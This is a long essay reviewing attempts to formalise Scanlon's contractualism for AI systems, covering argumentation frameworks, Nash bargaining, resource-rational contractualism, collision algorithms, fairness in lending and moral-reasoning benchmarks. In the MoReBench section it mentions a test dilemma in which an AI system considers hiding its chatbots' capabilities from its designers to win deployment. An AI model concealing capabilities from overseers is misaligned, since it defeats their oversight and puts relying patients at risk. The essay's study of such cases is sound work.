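The framework separates moral reasoning from reasoning about facts. People can challenge the weighted reasons, which have moral content, while the axioms are supposed to be factual and beyond dispute. This makes a derivation easy to check, because anyone can see which reason and which rules led to the verdict. But some moral judgments end up among the axioms.

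Suppose Sam smoked in the bedroom he shares with Rita, who has asthma. Then it is no longer obvious that the information belongs only to him. Who owns information depends on what people may reasonably keep from one another, which is close to the question the assistant is trying to answer. But "Sam owns the information" is an axiom, so no argument can attack it.

Rule 4 raises a similar problem. It gives a claim to whoever would receive the information, so a neighbour talking to the assistant would also have an argument for disclosure, provided he gave the news an autonomy weight of at least 2. If Sam didn't care much about his privacy, the neighbour would win. We could restrict the rule to people with a legitimate interest in the information, but to write it the designer would have to decide which interests are legitimate, which is a moral question.

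With only privacy and autonomy on its list of values, the assistant also can't represent the danger to Rita's health from her asthma, however serious it is. Adding wellbeing and a rule about health risks might give Rita an argument with a weight of 5 and reverse the verdict. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that the framework depends on the list it is given and can't discover new values.

They also note that reasoning in ASPIC+ is computationally hard in general, and they have not yet analysed the complexity of their own framework. The difficulty is mostly in building the arguments, since the grounded extension of a finite list can be found by passing through it repeatedly. They suggest generating only the necessary arguments, perhaps with a large language model. The model's output would then determine which objections entered the contest. If it left out Rita's asthma, nothing in the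 rest of the calculation would reveal the omission, even if every step were correct.

### One argument against a thousand

The thousand additional people in the table make no difference, because Sam's argument defeats each of theirs separately. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues intend this result, since they hold that contractualism forbids adding up different people's reasons. Scanlon held that view in 1998 but no longer holds it in the 2025 manuscript.

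In the cigarette case, the two versions of the theory might agree, because mere curiosity about Sam's smoking probably isn't a relevant reason, however many people share it. They differ more clearly in the rescue of the five swimmers. Suppose each person's life has a weight of 10. Then one argument supports going to the lone swimmer and five support going to the others. The single argument defeats each of the five and each of them defeats it, so the grounded extension contains none of them and the rescuer gets no verdict. On Scanlon's revised view, she must save the five.

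The framework produces this result because one argument can defeat any number of others. The lone swimmer's argument can defeat five opposing arguments or five thousand. In counterbalancing, each reason can offset only one other, so the larger group has reasons left over.

Changing the weights wouldn't solve this problem, because ASPIC+ compares arguments two at a time. Suppose a reason is sufficient against any one of ten opposing reasons, but not against all ten together. No ranking of pairs can express this. A designer could let several arguments jointly defeat one. But the designer would also have to let other people on the objector's side offset the opposing reasons, without letting them combine their own reasons into a single objection.

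### Earlier machines

*The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) proposes an architecture for machines that settle moral conflicts by argumentation. Its example is also a smart home, which monitors air quality and detects marijuana in a teenager's room. Possession is illegal where the family lives, and the house must choose whether to do nothing, alert the adults, or alert both the adults and the police. The family, the manufacturer and the legal system each supply norms as stakeholders.

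Scanlon would consider these the wrong parties. The legal system has no life that a principle could affect, so it can't have a personal reason to reject one. The teenager, who has the most to lose, appears only as a member of the family that owns the house. The people the law protects would have objections, but somebody would need to state them separately.

Two forerunners of the 2026 framework are closer to contractualism. *Moral agents as relational systems* (Vidal, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) proposed treating artificial systems as parties to a social contract. It argued that algorithms for maximising benefit are insensitive to how benefits and burdens are distributed, as long as the majority gains. *Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent* (Dalmasso, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus, 2025), presented at a workshop in October 2024, described a cleaning robot called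 Sweepy. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues know of no attempt to implement contractualism in an artificial agent before their own.

Sweepy combines predefined norms with feedback from its users. Dalmasso and colleagues report that in extensive simulations it learned to adapt its actions to the situation and the user's preferences. They consider this an advantage over utilitarian and duty-based models because it supports fairness and the user's autonomy.

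Dalmasso and colleagues use a looser contractualism than Scanlon's, in which an action is appropriate if the norms governing interactions between pairs of agents justify it. Scanlon would ask whether anyone could reasonably reject those norms. A robot might learn that its owner likes it to vacuum at midnight, and please him by doing so while keeping the downstairs neighbour awake. The owner's satisfaction is no evidence that the neighbour couldn't reasonably object.

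The 2026 framework at least gives the neighbour a way to object, if someone includes her. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues consider it more faithful to Scanlon than Sweepy is, because it uses structured arguments, and more flexible, because it relies on values instead of norms. The first claim seems right, since the framework sets different people's arguments directly against each other. The second is harder to assess, because the paper contains one worked example and no trial with a robot or people.

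### Logics of obligation

No published work appears to treat reasonable rejection in deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) or in a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). The tools exist, since researchers have already put logics of conditional obligation into proof assistants and used them to study paradoxes in population ethics.

Nor is the test itself difficult to write in ordinary logical notation:

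Wrong(x) ↔ ∀P [Permits(P, x) → ∃s Rejects(s, P)]

Here x is an act, P a principle and s a standpoint. Once someone had supplied the inputs, a proof assistant could check the derivation. But "Rejects" is a single unexplained term in the formula. To explain it, we would have to represent different people's reasons and say when one reason suffices against the others.

Many deontic logics assume a ranking of possible situations from better to worse, and treat an act as obligatory if people do it in all the best situations available. The ranking doesn't record who would have grounds to complain about what. A contractualist would have to construct it from individuals' objections before using the logic, and if we measure objections by how much each person loses compared with each alternative, the comparisons may form a cycle instead of a ranking.

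A proof assistant might therefore be more useful at first for examining the formula than for judging cases. For example, if "Permits" covered whatever a principle does not forbid, the proof assistant could derive McNaughton and Rawling's result that murder for hire is permissible, which would show that the definition needed changing.

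## Can simulated bargaining stand in for reasonable rejection?

All the formal versions of the test so far need somebody to judge how strong people's reasons are. In *virtual bargaining*, we instead predict what the affected people would agree to if they could negotiate, and treat that agreement as the answer.

Psychologists developed the idea to explain how people make moral judgments. Suppose you see smoke coming from a neighbour's shed while she is away. Entering other people's property is against the rules, but you go in with a bucket of water because she would obviously agree. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) turns this into instructions for a language model. The model lists everyone involved and the possible actions, then simulates a negotiation between fully informed people with unlimited time. It treats whatever they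 would settle on as the moral answer.

Scanlon's test gives the same verdict about the shed, since no one could reasonably reject a principle that lets people put out fires in their neighbours' sheds. The two methods can give different verdicts when people want different things and one person can walk away more easily than another.

### Multiplying the gains

To predict an agreement, we need a theory of bargaining. The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known one in 1950. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. If person i would get dᵢ without an agreement and uᵢ(x) under arrangement x, the predicted agreement is the one with the largest *Nash product*:

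(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ).

We consider only arrangements that leave nobody below their fallback, because two losses would otherwise multiply to a positive number.

Suppose two farmers, Carla and Dev, can earn 100 units a year by sharing a pump, and have to decide how to split the money. If neither can earn anything without the other, the disagreement point is (0, 0). If Carla has a spring on her land and could earn 40 alone, it is (40, 0).

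| Carla | Dev | Product from (0, 0) | Product from (40, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 70 | 30 | 2,100 | 900 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 800 |

They split the money equally in the first case and 70 to 30 in the second. Each gets their fallback plus half of what is left, so Carla's share is 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2. She can therefore gain as much by damaging Dev's fallback as by improving her own. If she had no spring but could credibly threaten to cost him 40, the disagreement point would be (0, −40) and she would again get 70.

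One clear advantage of the Nash product over the strongest-objection rule is that it doesn't need a common scale for different people's well-being. If we measure Carla's well-being in units a tenth the size, every product becomes ten times as large and the choice stays the same.

### What a better fallback buys

Maximizing the Nash product gives Dev only 30 because he has nowhere else to go. Scanlon rules out this kind of pressure when he requires an *unforced* agreement. In his test, having nowhere else to go would be a reason for Dev to object to a small share, and we would ask whether it was sufficient given Carla's reasons.

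The difference is greater when one person has nothing to offer. Suppose a swimmer is drowning, and saving him would cost a passer-by 1 unit. If he can't pay, she only loses by helping, so no agreement benefits both of them. If he can pay and his life is worth 1,000 units to him, the product of their gains is largest when each gains 499.5, so she would charge him 500.5 for the rescue.

A defender of bargaining could say that people should negotiate general principles in advance, when anyone might be the one who drowns. This would produce a duty of rescue among people who can all expect to need help and to give it. But the duty would not protect someone too disabled ever to rescue anybody, unless the others gained something else by including him.

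The problem comes from Scanlon's contrast between his own interactive test and the non-interactive theories of Gaus and Gauthier. For Gaus's citizens, the disagreement point is having no rule at all. In a non-interactive theory, Carla has to consider Dev's poverty only if it moves her or changes what he will accept, whereas in an interactive theory she has to consider it simply because it is his reason for wanting a larger share.

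People's moral judgments may be less interactive than Scanlon's theory. *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power* (Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2025) reports five experiments with 3,025 participants in the United States. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them must climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Sam has more bargaining power because he has less to lose. Across such stories, participants thought it more appropriate for the person with more power to ask the other to do the unpleasant job, and more appropriate for that person to refuse to do it.

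These results support virtual bargaining as a description of how people judge. But participants may simply have thought that whoever gains most should do the dirty work. That explanation is hard to separate from one based on bargaining power, because the person who gains most also loses most if the deal fails. If power itself affects people's judgments, a machine that predicts those judgments accurately will also favour the powerful. Le Pargneux and Cushman note that contractualist theories in Kant's tradition avoid this by assuming that people bargain from equal positions.

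### Choosing a fair disagreement point

We could stipulate a fair disagreement point instead of using the one people actually face. Rawls took this approach. He denied that "To persons according to their threat advantage" is a basis for political justice (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He measured mutual advantage from an equal division, not from people's present holdings, which may result largely from luck. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* makes a related proposal within Nash's framework, treating disagreement points as rights and choosing them to equalise bargaining power.

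If we set the disagreement point at (0, 0), Carla and Dev split the money equally even though she has a spring. But we then assume that she may not profit from the spring in their negotiation. That seems right if she made it by diverting a stream from Dev's land, but less obviously right if she spent ten years digging for water. To choose the disagreement point, we have to decide what each of them is entitled to before they bargain, which is a large part of what we wanted the moral theory to tell us.

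The formula does little to constrain the choice of disagreement point. Carla's share is 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, so we can produce any division by picking the right one. For example, (80, 0) gives her 90. A derivation check would confirm that 90 follows from (80, 0), but someone would still have to justify setting Carla's disagreement payoff at 80.

A contractualist could use Scanlon's test to choose the disagreement point, by asking which starting positions no one could reasonably reject. Once the test had settled the entitlements, bargaining would settle the details. This arrangement is sensible, but bargaining would not be standing in for reasonable rejection.

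Even with an equal disagreement point, maximizing the product may not favor the person in greater need. Suppose neither farmer can earn anything alone, and Carla's well-being rises in proportion to her income. Dev is so poor that the first few units matter far more to him than later ones, so his well-being is the square root of his income. If Carla gets x, the product is x × √(100 − x), which is largest when x is about 67. Dev needs the money more but gets only about 33, because he is anxious to avoid ending up with nothing and so settles for less.

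We can't correct this by saying that his need is greater than hers, because the Nash product doesn't compare different people's well-being. It therefore leaves out information that Scanlon's test requires, even though doing without a common scale looked like an advantage.

### Do people multiply or add?

The Nash product might still describe what people consider a good compromise. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested it against simple addition. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would affect three equally large groups, for example by shortening their journeys to appointments or lengthening their lives. Participants chose the "best compromise".

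In one example, a proposal reduces the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two. A second proposal reduces it by $51 for everyone, and a third is less generous. Adding the three groups' reductions gives 203 for the first proposal and 153 for the second, which favours the unequal proposal. Multiplying them gives 10,201 and 132,651, which favours the equal one.

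Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. One group saw only text, while the others also saw a bar chart, a three-dimensional chart or both. The bar chart represented the sum as an area, and the three-dimensional chart represented the product as a volume. The table shows the results for scenarios built from the amounts 1, 51 and 101.

| Responses | Text only | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the product's answer when the rules disagreed | 116 of 216 | 145 to 165 of 216 |
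| Chose the sum's answer when the rules disagreed | 37 of 216 | 24 to 38 of 216 |
| Chose the shared answer when the rules agreed | 56 of 132 | 85 to 100 of 132 |

Participants clearly preferred the product's answer to the sum's, even with charts designed to make the sum easy to see. They also preferred it to the answers given by maximin and by a sum with a penalty for inequality. But without charts, only 42 per cent chose the answer that both the product and the sum supported, compared with the third expected from guessing. This suggests that many found the numbers hard to follow.

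The evidence does not fully support Moore and colleagues' conclusion that people have contractualist intuitions about compromise. As they point out, maximising the product of people's benefits is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of those benefits. A logarithm rises more slowly as a person gets more, so this sum gives extra weight to those who have less. A utilitarian who thought that each extra dollar did less good than the last could give the same answers.

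The product also lets many small benefits outweigh a large one. Suppose that interrupting the football match would raise Jones's gain from 1 to 10, while leaving it on would raise each viewer's gain from 100 to 101. Interrupting the match multiplies the product by 10, while leaving it on multiplies the product by 1.01 for each viewer. Since 1.01²³² is slightly more than 10, maximizing the product leaves Jones in pain if there are at least 232 viewers. Scanlon holds that the station should help him, however many people are watching.

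The study also didn't test the part of bargaining theory that conflicts most with Scanlon's view, the idea that a group with a better fallback should get more. Moore and colleagues describe the fallback, or disagreement point, as 1, although their formula multiplies the full amounts and so in effect measures gains from zero. Either way, all three groups had the same fallback, so the results can't show whether people accept this idea.

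The researchers gave the same task to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 performed best. Like the human participants, it favoured the product when the rules disagreed. When the rules agreed, it did better on scenarios with randomly chosen amounts than on those built from 1, 51 and 101, where it beat chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the product. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models performed closer to chance. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study, so these results are out of date.

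### Saving effort

Even if we accept ideal bargaining as the standard, no one can simulate a perfect negotiation every time a decision affects somebody else. Levine and colleagues therefore propose *resource-rational contractualism*, which says that an AI system should approximate the ideal agreement with less demanding methods, choosing among them according to the stakes and the effort required.

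The methods can be arranged along two dimensions. The first is whether people actually negotiate, a system simulates the negotiation, or the system reuses an earlier result. The second is whether the negotiation concerns a single case, how much weight to give each person's welfare, or a general rule.

| | Single case | Weights for people's welfare | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual negotiation | A citizens' assembly | A public health body setting priorities | A legislature |
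| Simulated negotiation | Virtual bargaining | Working out how much weight a choice seems to give each person | Asking what would happen if everyone followed the rule |
| Stored result | A precedent | Weights set in advance | An existing rule |

A system would normally follow a rule such as "Don't open other people's files", and simulate a negotiation only when the situation was unusual and the stakes were high enough. If circumstances changed, it could use the simulation to revise the rule. Levine and colleagues think this would help AI systems interpret rules that people have deliberately kept simple. For example, a sign may say "Emergency vehicles only", but whoever put it there would probably want to let through a doctor driving her own car to an emergency. The approach could also limit what a personal assistant will do for its user, because the assistant would consider what the other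 people affected would accept.

To choose a method, the system maximises the expected Nash product minus a penalty for the computing the method requires. This is intuitive, but subtracting the penalty makes the choice depend on the units used to measure each person's well-being, which comparing Nash products alone does not. Suppose that following a rule gives a product of 900 with a penalty of 1, while simulating a negotiation gives a product of 1,000 with a penalty of 200. The rule wins by 899 to 800. If we measure one person's well-being in units a tenth the size, the products become 9,000 and 10,000, and the simulation wins by 9,800 to 8,999. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible way to make their proposal precise. A working version would need a common scale for people's gains and the computing penalty.

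### Forks in the lawn

Levine and colleagues tested the proposal on four models released in 2025: o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. In the easy cases, Hank would earn less than $20 for serious damage, such as breaking all the windows, and in the hard cases more than $1 million for something trivial, such as sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. The main test used 240 stories about AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In one, an agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague it can't contact.

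The researchers counted keeping the rule as correct in every easy case and breaking it as correct in every hard one. They reasoned that in the hard cases, the person the rule protects would agree to the violation because everyone, including that person, would benefit.

Models that followed rules used few tokens (the units of text that a model produces) but often gave the wrong answer in hard cases. Models that simulated bargaining were almost always right but used the most tokens. When the prompt let models choose between the methods, they usually followed rules in easy cases and simulated bargaining more often in hard ones, so their accuracy and token use fell in between. Models asked only for a yes or no used very few tokens and were reasonably accurate, though less so in hard cases. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from having the choice of methods.

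The experiment shows that a prompt can change how much effort a model spends on a moral question. It is weaker evidence on whether simulated bargaining gives the right answers. The bargaining prompt told models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore any other ideas about morality, and the researchers also used mutual benefit to decide which answers were correct. High accuracy therefore means that the models applied that standard well. An input check would test whether mutual benefit was the right standard.

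For Scanlon, the answer would depend on what it would be like to live under a general principle. The bargaining prompt excludes this consideration by telling the model to assume its decision won't necessarily set a precedent. The colleague might not mind an agent opening this file. But she has a strong reason to object to a principle that lets agents open her files whenever they predict she would agree, because she could then never count on a file staying private.

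Predicting that people would agree is also different from knowing that they do. Levine and colleagues give the example of a New Year's Eve party in a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If all the neighbours have agreed to the party, there is a good case for letting it continue. But an assistant that only predicts their agreement may be wrong about the neighbour who has to get up at five, and if it doesn't ask him, he can't correct it.

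### Standards for each kind of system

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that AI systems should follow standards that the affected people negotiate for each role. Developers often instead train a system on a single score that combines many people's preferences. Under negotiated standards, a self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, for example, while a personal assistant would serve its user without harming others.

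Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument for agreed standards is partly practical. A system that maximised the satisfaction of everyone's preferences would need an impartially benevolent developer, whereas self-interested companies and users can agree to standards that benefit them all. Following a limited set of standards is also easier than working out what everybody wants. On moral grounds, they argue that people will probably never agree on one scale for ranking all outcomes, but can still agree on standards for living together. Where people haven't agreed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using virtual bargaining to predict what those people would accept.

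They distinguish two accounts of a fair agreement. On the first, an agreement is fair if everybody gains compared with a fair starting position. On the second, which they associate with Rawls and Scanlon, people must be able to justify the terms to one another as reasonable persons. They lean towards the second, and say the standards for AI should rest on grounds that no one can reasonably reject.

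This is in tension with their practical argument. A company with a strong fallback has a self-interested reason to accept only standards that leave it better off than having no agreement. But people harmed by its product may have sufficient reason to reject every standard that would satisfy the company. The company would then need some motive besides self-interest, such as a legal penalty or a wish to treat people fairly. Bargaining may show which standards companies will adopt voluntarily, but not necessarily which ones they ought to adopt.

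One of their examples also makes rejection too easy. Most users might like a language model that could reproduce copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto, which they say Scanlon's theory could justify. However, someone with a veto doesn't need a good reason to use it. Under Scanlon's test, the copyright holders' objection succeeds only if it is sufficient given readers' reasons for wanting the stories, such as a blind reader's need for an accessible copy.

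### Checking an approximation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also distinguish a decision procedure from the standard that makes a decision right. A defender of virtual bargaining could use this distinction to answer many of the objections. Reasonable rejection would remain the standard, and simulated bargaining would be a practical way to approximate it. But we would then need to know how good the approximation was without being able to calculate the ideal answer.

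We can sometimes show that a quick method comes close to the maximum Nash product without searching for the best division. When Carla has her spring, she and Dev have 60 units to divide beyond their fallbacks. If two gains add up to 60, their product can't exceed 30 × 30 = 900. So if a quick method gives them gains of 25 and 35, the product is 875, which is at least 97 per cent of the maximum.

Reasonable rejection has no similar measure of distance. The rule that let landlords warn tenants of fire by ringing a bell worked for everyone in the building except the deaf tenant. A single sufficient objection rules out a principle, so it makes no sense to call the rule 97 per cent acceptable because most tenants could hear the bell. For the same reason, a method that finds nearly all the objections can still give the wrong verdict.

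Another way to check is to ask real people. Levine and colleagues suggest having AI systems argue on behalf of different stakeholders, with a human committee accepting or rejecting the result. The committee might notice that a simulation had misjudged what somebody wanted. But its approval would not show that the principle was justified, because people who are desperate or have learned not to complain may accept bad terms.

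A better test of the approximation would use cases that careful judges had already decided by Scanlon's standard, without considering what the parties would agree to. It would have to include cases where some people have nothing to offer, where people would fare very differently without an agreement, and where many people each gain a small benefit, because bargaining is most likely to go wrong there. Even if simulated bargaining matched the judges' decisions, that would give only limited support for relying on it in new cases.

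Simulated bargaining may be more useful for finding objections than for reaching verdicts. Suppose a simulated Carla and Dev both refuse an equal split. Carla says she could earn 40 without him, and Dev says he can't feed his children on 50. Scanlon's test should clearly consider Dev's reason, because anyone in his position would have it. It should consider Carla's only if she has a claim to the spring beyond the bargaining power it gives her. Someone would still have to judge whether either reason was sufficient to reject the split, but the simulation might have turned up a reason nobody had thought of.

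## What has been tried on automated decisions and language models?

When a driverless car is about to hit someone, there is no time to collect real or simulated objections, so its programmers must choose a rule in advance. One early proposal took its rule from Rawls.

### A rule for collisions

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, offered an alternative to utilitarian programming for cars. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under every available action. It then does what a self-interested person would agree to behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Leben follows Rawls in thinking such a person would use maximin.

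The 2017 Philosophical Disquisitions blog post on the proposal, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars*, works through a case with invented probabilities. Four pedestrians stumble into the road. The car can brake and still hit them, or swerve into a wall with its one passenger inside.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
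| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The lowest chance is higher if the car brakes, so it brakes. On average 1.19 of the five people survive, compared with 3.97 if it swerves. (If two actions tied at the lowest chance, Leben's car would compare the next-lowest chances, and choose at random if nothing separated them.)

The strongest-objection rule gives the same answer as maximin here, which is to brake, because the passenger loses 0.98 if the car swerves and each pedestrian loses only 0.94 if it brakes. Scanlon's revised view probably requires the car to swerve. If 0.94 and 0.98 are close enough to count as equivalent, one pedestrian's reason can offset the passenger's, which leaves the other three pedestrians' reasons to decide in favor of swerving.

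Philosophical Disquisitions summarises several objections that Leben considers. One is that the rule rewards people for being unprotected. Suppose the passenger buys a better airbag, which raises his chance of surviving a crash into the wall from 0.01 to 0.06. The lowest chance of survival is now higher if the car swerves, so the car swerves, and the airbag has cut his chance from 0.99 to 0.06. The reply is that such dilemmas are rare and that precautions help in every other kind of accident. That is probably enough to keep people buying airbags, but the passenger can still object to a principle under which the car puts him at risk because he protected himself.

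Another objection is that the car kills more people than it needs to. Leben answers that this seems less strange to someone who doesn't know which person they will be, and that any rule we follow consistently will sometimes give surprising results. The second answer applies to every rule, so it can't be a reason to prefer this one.

Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects Leben's proposal. Keeling treats the problem as one of allocating risks of harm between people when the car has to impose a risk on somebody. On that view, it matters how much each person's risk changes, and maximin ignores this. Suppose the passenger is having a heart attack and will survive with a probability of 0.03 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves. A single pedestrian will survive with a probability of 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.99 if it swerves. Maximin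 requires braking, which raises the passenger's chance of survival by two percentage points and lowers the pedestrian's by 94, compared with swerving.

A contractualist need not defend this result. Leben, in *Ethics for Robots*, treats moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and thinks engineers should work on that problem directly instead of imitating human moral psychology. Scanlon's parties want to justify themselves to one another, so the passenger with the heart attack would have to consider what the pedestrian would lose for him to gain his two points.

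### The worst-off group

Minimax group fairness is machine learning's version of maximin. Suppose a lender wants a classifier, a program that predicts which applicants will repay. Let R(g, h) be the error rate of classifier h on group g. Under minimax group fairness, the lender chooses the classifier h whose largest R(g, h) across the groups is smallest.

A common way to train such a classifier is in rounds. The program fits the classifier, measures the error in each group, gives more weight to applicants from the groups with the highest error, and fits it again.

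The figures here are invented.

| Classifier | Error in group A | Error in group B | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| N | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| E | 21% | 21% | 21% |

A lender who insisted on equal error rates would choose E, although both groups do worse under E than under M or N. A lender who used minimax fairness would avoid this and choose N. But compared with M, N raises group A's error rate by eight points to lower group B's by one. If we treated each group as a single objector and compared what each loses, we would choose M.

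A contractualist would also hesitate to treat a group as an objector, because a group's error rate covers many people, some of whom have no complaint. Moving from M to N lowers group B's error rate, but N may refuse a reliable borrower in that group whom M would have accepted. She could fairly object that her group's lower error rate doesn't justify refusing her.

The error rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Group B's 20 per cent might consist entirely of people refused loans they would have repaid, or entirely of people who received loans they couldn't afford. These people have different objections. A lender can weight the two kinds of mistake differently, but to do so it has to decide how bad each is for the person concerned.

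Minimax training differs from Scanlon's test most in the alternatives it covers. It searches only classifiers of a given type, which all use the same data and output a yes or a no. A loan applicant might object that the lender could have asked her one more question, offered a smaller loan, or had a member of staff look at her case. None of these is a classifier, so the training can't select them.

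### What a refused applicant needs to know

Suppose Leila, a courier, applies to her credit union for £1,000 to repair her van. A program refuses her within a second. It refuses everyone who has missed a payment in the past twelve months, and she missed one on an earlier loan while she was in hospital. She receives only a message that her application was unsuccessful.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in "The Right to Explanation" (2022), argues that people have a right to explanations from institutions that make important decisions about them. She bases this right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People who understand how an institution decides can plan with its rules in mind, and later challenge a mistake or hold someone responsible for an unfair rule.

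Contractualism implies fairly exactly what Leila would need to know. She needs the facts the program used about her, in case the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. She also needs the rule. A lender might tell her that she would have received the loan if she had missed no payments, which would help her plan for next year but wouldn't tell her whether she has a good objection now. That depends on how the alternatives would burden other people, so she also needs to know why the credit union uses the rule, how well a missed payment predicts default, and what it would cost to hear explanations like hers.

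Under Scanlon's test, a principle is rejectable if someone in Leila's position *could* reasonably reject it, even if no actual applicant ever learns of the rule. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't change whether a lending rule is acceptable. But it makes the objections harder to find, because the people who know most about them don't know there is a rule to object to.

We can also test the principle that lenders may refuse people without giving reasons. Under this principle, applicants can't correct errors or prepare for the next application. Lenders will reply that people who know a rule can cheat it. This is a weak reason in Leila's case, because she can't go back and make the payment. It is a stronger reason for keeping secret a rule that detects forged payslips. A sensible alternative there would be to let an independent auditor examine the rule on applicants' behalf.

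### Marking the argument

Someone could ask a language model to find and weigh the objections to a rule like this one. *MoReBench* (2025) measures how well models reason about moral dilemmas, not which option they choose. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, wrote marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each dilemma has 20 to 49 criteria, and a second expert reviewed every set.

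In one case, the leader of a research expedition in the Himalayas must decide whether to go on when the team's strongest climber shows signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns credit for pointing out that if the strongest climber is ill, others may soon be too. It loses credit for recommending that the team leave him behind. Weights run from +3 for something critically important to −3 for a critical error.

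A language model then reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The model agreed with one expert's markings about as well as a second expert did. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns by including what it should and avoiding what it should not. If three criteria are weighted 3, 2 and −3, where the negative weight marks an error to avoid, an answer that met only the first would score 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent. Errors to avoid make up about a tenth of the weight across the collection, so a blank answer would score about 10 per cent.

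A separate set of 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories, tests whether models can reason within a given theory. The experts wrote the criteria for these dilemmas from the perspective of the theory, and the models received a definition of it. The table gives average scores for 14 models, both for the reasoning they produced before answering and for the answer.

| Theory | Reasoning before the answer | Final answer |
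|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Bentham's act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

In their prior reasoning, the models did significantly better on the top two theories than on the bottom two, with contractualism in between. The researchers suggest that Kantian and utilitarian arguments may be more common in academic writing, or that training on people's preferences may favour them.

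Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest contractualist score for prior reasoning, 41.3, but scores 72.6 for its final answers. Its developer releases only summaries of the prior reasoning, so the low score may reflect the summaries more than the reasoning itself. On final answers, the contractualist scores range from 62.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.4 for GPT-5-mini.

The definition of contractualism also differs from Scanlon's view. Models must judge whether each affected person could reasonably accept a principle, rather than whether anyone could reasonably reject it, so a principle that exploits very self-sacrificing people could pass. Like Scanlon in 1998, the definition rules out adding up benefits and harms across people. A model might therefore lose marks for using counterbalancing, even though that would bring it closer to his 2025 manuscript.

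### High marks for opposite verdicts

The researchers checked that their criteria don't favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 of the general cases, some experts wrote high-quality arguments for one option and other experts did the same for the opposite option. The two sets scored 53 and 55 on average, with no significant difference.

That is a good result for a test of reasoning, and it limits what a high score can tell us. If equally good arguments for opposite verdicts get the same marks, the marks can't show which verdict is right. (The models' final answers averaged 72.3 on the general dilemmas, well above the philosophers. The comparison is rough, since the philosophers had only about 500 words, but it suggests that the criteria reward mentioning a lot of considerations.)

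*MoReBench* also tests how much a model's verdict depends on the argument it is given, by replacing the model's own reasoning with an argument written by a philosopher. GPT-oss-120b changed its choice about 2 per cent of the time when the philosopher's argument supported that choice, and about 81 per cent of the time when the argument supported the other option. So this model was good at drawing the conclusion that its reasoning led to but did little to test whether the reasoning was good, which means it would be better at checking derivations than at checking inputs.

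Mistakes on individual dilemmas support the same conclusion. In one dilemma, an AI system considers hiding from its designers how capable its mental health chatbots are, so that the designers will agree to deploy them. Gemini 2.5 Flash discussed honesty towards the designers at length but never considered what the system owed to the patients who would rely on it. Across all models, final answers satisfied about 69 per cent of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations. Leaving out a group of patients can reverse the verdict in Scanlon's test, even though it loses just three points under a points system.

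### Asking the same question twice

A verdict should at least not depend on how someone words the question. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this by presenting the same choice in two ways. In one dilemma, you owe an old debt to a relative who has become rich while you are struggling. In the first version, you haven't arranged to repay it and must decide whether to do so. In the second, you have already scheduled the transfer and must decide whether to cancel it.

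If you think you should pay, you should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. If you think you should keep the money, you should answer no and then yes. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias, because you prefer whatever happens when you do nothing, and two yeses as action bias, because you prefer to intervene either way.

Lee and colleagues used contractualism, along with four other moral theories, to select the dilemmas. They started with 680 ambiguous scenarios, had one model write the paired versions, and had another answer them as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept the 218 scenarios in which at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and at least one consistently favoured the other. The contractualist disagreed with the utilitarian in 84 of these scenarios but with the virtue ethicist in only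 12.

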